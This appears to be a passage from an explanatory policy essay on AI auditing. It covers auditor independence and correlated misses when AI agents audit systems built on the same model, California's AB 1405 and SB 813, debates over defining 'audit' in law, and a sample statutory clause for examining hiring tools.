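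It is hard to decide which changes to a model should cancel its certificate. If every small adjustment did, the vendor might never have a valid certificate, but several small adjustments can add up to a large change. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. Auditors also need to know whether the model has changed. To find out, at AAL-2 they would compare statistical signatures of the model they tested with those of the model on sale.

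### AI agents as auditors

Some audit teams now use AI agents to check every record continuously instead of a sample. An agent built on the same model as the system it checks may miss the same problems, and the usual independence rules on fees and contracts do not cover this risk.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three things: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence unnoticed. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the developer's own model and relies on the system's account of itself, the audit gets 3 for control but 0 overall. An auditor whose technology is undisclosed can get at most 1 for shared technology. The paper also requires a named person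 to sign the audit opinion.

More AI auditors add less than their number suggests if they tend to miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the effective number of auditors with a formula from survey sampling:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between auditors' misses is r, n auditors are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent auditors. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if all the auditors miss exactly the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5, five auditors would be equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent auditors. A hundred would be equivalent to only 1.98, and no number of them would be equivalent to more than two. With a correlation of 0.1, five auditors would be equivalent to about 3.6.

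A correlation near 0.5 between auditors' judgments is plausible. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges would, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. But those judges were marking text, and auditors may behave differently.

The formula also measures how reliable the auditors' average verdict is, not the chance that at least one of them notices a fault. Two models that fit the same data on pairs of auditors give different estimates of that chance. With nine auditors, one model predicts that 4.6% of faults would escape all of them, and the other predicts 0.9%.

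Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how well different audits would catch four kinds of fault that an AI agent had missed when checking invoices. In their model, an internal team that uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs finds and reports 5.9% of the faults of two kinds and none of the other two. An outside firm with different technology and records that reveal tampering finds and reports at least 77.3% of the faults of every kind.

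These percentages come from assumed values, not from an experiment. The 5.9% depends on assuming that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, and that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out false alarms and any faults that the human auditors would find themselves. The zero for altered logs is more reliable because it requires only that the alteration cannot be detected from the logs themselves.

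In the model, an internal team with different technology and tamper-evident records also scores well above an outside firm that uses the developer's model family (51.6% against 8.9% in the worst case). If this held for real audits, a law that regulated only who hires the auditor would miss a larger source of error. To test this, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in AI agents and measuring how many are found by auditors with different amounts of shared technology. They would include panels of at least three auditors, since results from pairs cannot show whether adding more auditors would help.

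## Whether the law should fix what the words mean

A vendor can call almost any check of its hiring tool an audit, even one done by an AI agent running on the same model as the tool. California has started to restrict the word. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that his office described as the first of their kind in the country. AB 1405 limits who may carry out certain AI audits, and SB 813 starts a process for deciding which auditors the state should recognise.

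### The case for fixed meanings

A hospital that sees the word "audited" in a hiring tool's brochure learns much less than a bank that reads that a borrower's accounts were audited, because the accounting profession's rules settle most of what a financial audit involves. *Who Audits the Auditors?* warns that without clear standards, claims that a system has been audited are hard to verify and may make harm worse. In audit washing, a company usually passes off a narrow test as a full examination. Partly for this reason, ForHumanity wants to reserve a capitalised "Audit" for work that follows the model of financial auditing. Journalists mix the terms too. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes mandatory "audits" that "evaluators" would conduct.

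Courts may soon rely on the word as well. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) covers lawsuits over harm from an AI system. If an audit took place under a standard identified through the new process, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If a 58-year-old nurse sued over a tool that marks down older applicants, and the audit had compared only sexes and races, a jury that did not know this might give the vendor credit for a test for age bias that nobody ran. The provision applies whatever the audit's result, so if the tool had failed, the nurse's lawyer would presumably be the one to bring up the audit.

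A restricted title also lets a regulator penalise a bad auditor by withdrawing the title. At present, an AI auditor that passes every tool it examines risks mainly its reputation, and only if customers find out. If auditors must register to do the work, the regulator can put a bad one out of business by striking it off the register.

### What California restricts

From 1 January 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor pays an annual fee, describes itself in up to 500 words, and lists its certifications and the California laws it audits under. It also files its standard procedure, including the basis for any claims it makes about accuracy. It does not have to pass an exam, so registration does not show that it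 is competent, and the agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules on conduct are stricter. A registered auditor may not audit its own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though the client may pay it a reasonable fee. People working on the audit may not seek a job with the client during it, and anyone who was responsible for the audited work as the client's employee in the previous 12 months may not take part. Legislators dropped a provision in an earlier version that would also have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit.

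The auditor's report must give the scope, the results, possible remedies and anything the auditor could not examine. It goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration, after notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Anyone can report misconduct, but a rejected applicant would rarely see the audit report. The auditor's own staff are more likely to report misconduct, and the law forbids auditors from retaliating against them.

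A "covered AI audit" is "an audit conducted to assess" the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. The definition doesn't specify what counts as an audit, so a firm that checked the same controls but called its work a "compliance review" could argue that it need not register. A firm that tested whether the hiring tool picks good nurses could advertise an "AI audit" without registering, because state law does not require the tool to pick well. "State law" presumably means California's, so a firm in San Francisco could also audit OpenAI under the Illinois Act without registering. Yet the Transparency Coalition describes the law as stopping unregistered firms from conducting "an AI audit" of any kind.

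SB 813 adds a higher tier. By 1 January 2028 the same agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and follow existing professional standards where practicable. The companies being assessed may pay these organisations market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

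AB 1405 and SB 813 define "AI auditor" differently, although Newsom signed them on the same day. AB 1405 defines it as anyone who assesses an AI system for a third party. SB 813 defines it as anyone who conducts a covered audit for a third party, explicitly including universities and non-profits. SB 813 also classifies every verification organisation as an AI auditor. An AI auditor by definition checks compliance with state law, but the law lets a verification organisation register without doing so. The agency can probably fix this in regulations.

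Neither law requires any company to undergo an audit. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a voluntary framework. Under an earlier version of the bill, a new state commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California has decided who may audit, but not yet which companies must be audited or what standards they should be audited against.

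### The case against fixed meanings

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because national and international standards are still developing and California's rules might conflict with them. Its members might have to pay for the audits, but so might OpenAI, which supported the laws. Lam and colleagues, who want a precise definition of their own, conceded in 2024 that people who audit AI for compliance had agreed on almost no practices or standards.

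New York City has already fixed the meaning of "bias audit" in law. Its precise rules made potential violations easier to spot, but they also gave that official name to a narrow calculation. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the law as one whose scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Employers avoided the law through its definition of the tools it covers, and defining the audit precisely could not prevent that.

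Early definitions may also favour groups that are already organised. ACCA, an international accountancy body, has published the claim that accountants are "already equipped to evaluate systems". In California, licensed accountants have to register, but the state treats them as meeting AB 1405's rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's own, provided their reports address the required subject matter. If an accountant breaks the law, the state accountancy board investigates. This gives accountants an advantage, though a defensible one, since their profession's rules are older and more detailed than AB 1405's.

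The fee could matter more. State officials estimated that the 2025 version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The agency may set fees to recover its reasonable costs. If fees covered all of a similar cost and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. Deloitte could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might give up auditing.

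Researchers and journalists have a different worry, because the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit, paid or not. The AI Now Institute counts ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software used in criminal sentencing as an audit, and ProPublica had no client. A journalist who studies a tool's scores from outside would probably be safe in California, since a covered audit concerns what a company has put in place to comply with the law. A university would be at greater risk if a trade union asked it to judge a vendor's controls from leaked documents. Outside researchers already take legal risks. Stanford HAI assessed seven leading developers and found that none fully protected them. An exemption for public-interest research would remove most of this problem, but AB 1405 does not contain one.

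A government can also vouch for good assessors without stopping anyone else from using the word, as Britain plans to do with a voluntary code. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund assessors. Unlike a registry, such a body would make assessors less dependent on the companies they assess.

### Scope and independence instead of names

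In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025), who works at CDT, thinks arguments over definitions can distract people from what an assessment is for. Bogen accepts that vague terms create mismatched expectations, but wants people to state their goals before they argue about what to call things. One person who calls for audits may want a company to show that it follows a set of rules, while another may want evidence for a lawsuit. A reasonably independent assessor with a checklist could satisfy the first, but the second needs particular facts, or a result that crosses a threshold set in advance.

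Bogen places assessments on a spectrum of scope, from broad to narrow. For the hiring tool, it might look like this:

| Scope | A question about the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | What harm could it do to nurses, including harm nobody has thought of? |
| Structured | Which rights on an agreed list, such as privacy and equal treatment, could it affect? |
| Focused | Does it discriminate by race? |
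| Specific | Is the impact ratio for every racial group at least 0.8? |

Independence is a separate scale, running from a company's own staff to outsiders who choose what to investigate and how to describe their findings. An employee can calculate an impact ratio, and an outsider can explore without a set list of things to check. Bogen classes bias audits as "focused" and the measurement of impact ratios as "specific", which is a narrower category. New York's "bias audit" is therefore narrower than its name suggests, because it calls for measuring impact ratios.

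In September 2026, CDT followed this with eight conditions for effective third-party assessment. It fears that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A legislature could define "audit" precisely and still have all of these problems.

### A drafting exercise

A legislator who wants somebody to check the hiring tool might write "the developer shall obtain an independent audit" or "the developer shall obtain assurance". Neither sentence settles much:

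| | "An independent audit" | "Assurance" |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Somebody outside the developer, in some sense | Possibly the developer's own staff |
| Criteria | Whatever the developer and the auditor agree | Whatever the developer finds reassuring |
| Access | Whatever the developer allows | The same |
| Level of confidence | Not stated | Some, with no minimum |
| Recipient of the report | The developer | The developer, if there is a report |
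| Consequence of a bad result | None | Perhaps the developer has to try again |

The main advantage of the first sentence is the word "independent", and even its meaning is uncertain. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluators, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who used to work for the developer, gave his shares to his sister, and receives a lucrative job offer from her during the evaluation. AB 1405 would address the job offer, because it would bar anyone from negotiating for one during an audit. It has no specific rule for an auditor that fears losing access to the next model if its report is critical.

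The second sentence would let a developer rely on the interviews and ratings that Kim and colleagues propose, which someone from another of the developer's departments could carry out. Its advantage is that a damning report would hardly count as assurance, but this also gives the developer a reason to keep hiring assessors until one is satisfied.

A legislator could instead write a clause that uses neither noun:

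1. Before selling a tool that ranks job applicants, and every year afterwards, the developer shall submit it to an examiner whom the regulator chooses and pays from a levy on developers.
2. The examiner shall determine whether the impact ratio for each group in the Schedule is at least 0.8, and shall look for other unjustified disadvantages to applicants.
3. The developer shall give the examiner the version on sale, the records that the examiner selects, and access to its staff.
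4. The examiner shall do enough work to be highly confident of each ratio, and shall state how confident it is of its other findings.
5. The examiner shall send the full report to the regulator and the developer on the same day, and the regulator shall publish a summary within 30 days.
6. If a ratio is below 0.8, the developer shall stop selling the tool until it corrects the fault or satisfies the regulator that the difference is justified.

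People could object to every line, but each is specific enough to argue about. A vendor might think 0.8 too strict, and an applicants' group might want the full report. The line on access would need more detail. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports a complaint by Carly Tryens, writing for the auditing institute AVERI, that laws require security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them. Sending the report straight to the regulator follows *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, which argues that confidentiality agreements should never keep an assessor's findings from regulators.

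The same exercise is much harder for catastrophic risk, because the second line would have no equivalent of 0.8. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* proposes imposing the duty first and letting regulators settle the criteria afterwards. California has done the reverse, with criteria due in 2028 and no duty. If the duty comes first, developers pay for assessments before anyone knows what counts as passing, but the people writing the criteria have real assessments to learn from, which California's working groups may lack.

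Adding the words "this examination is an audit" to the clause would not change the duties in it, but it might affect whether other laws apply. AB 1405 covers only audits, so a Californian examiner might avoid the registry if the clause didn't use the word. The word "audit" can also bring in a whole body of rules, as it does in a law about company accounts. This works only if the rules exist, which is why the Illinois law's reference to auditing standards settles so little.

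The word "audit" has the most influence in advertising, where buyers such as hospitals see it. A legislature could forbid vendors to describe a tool as "audited" unless they link to a report that states the assessor, the criteria and the result. It could do this before anyone agreed on the right way to audit AI, and journalists could still call their own investigations audits.
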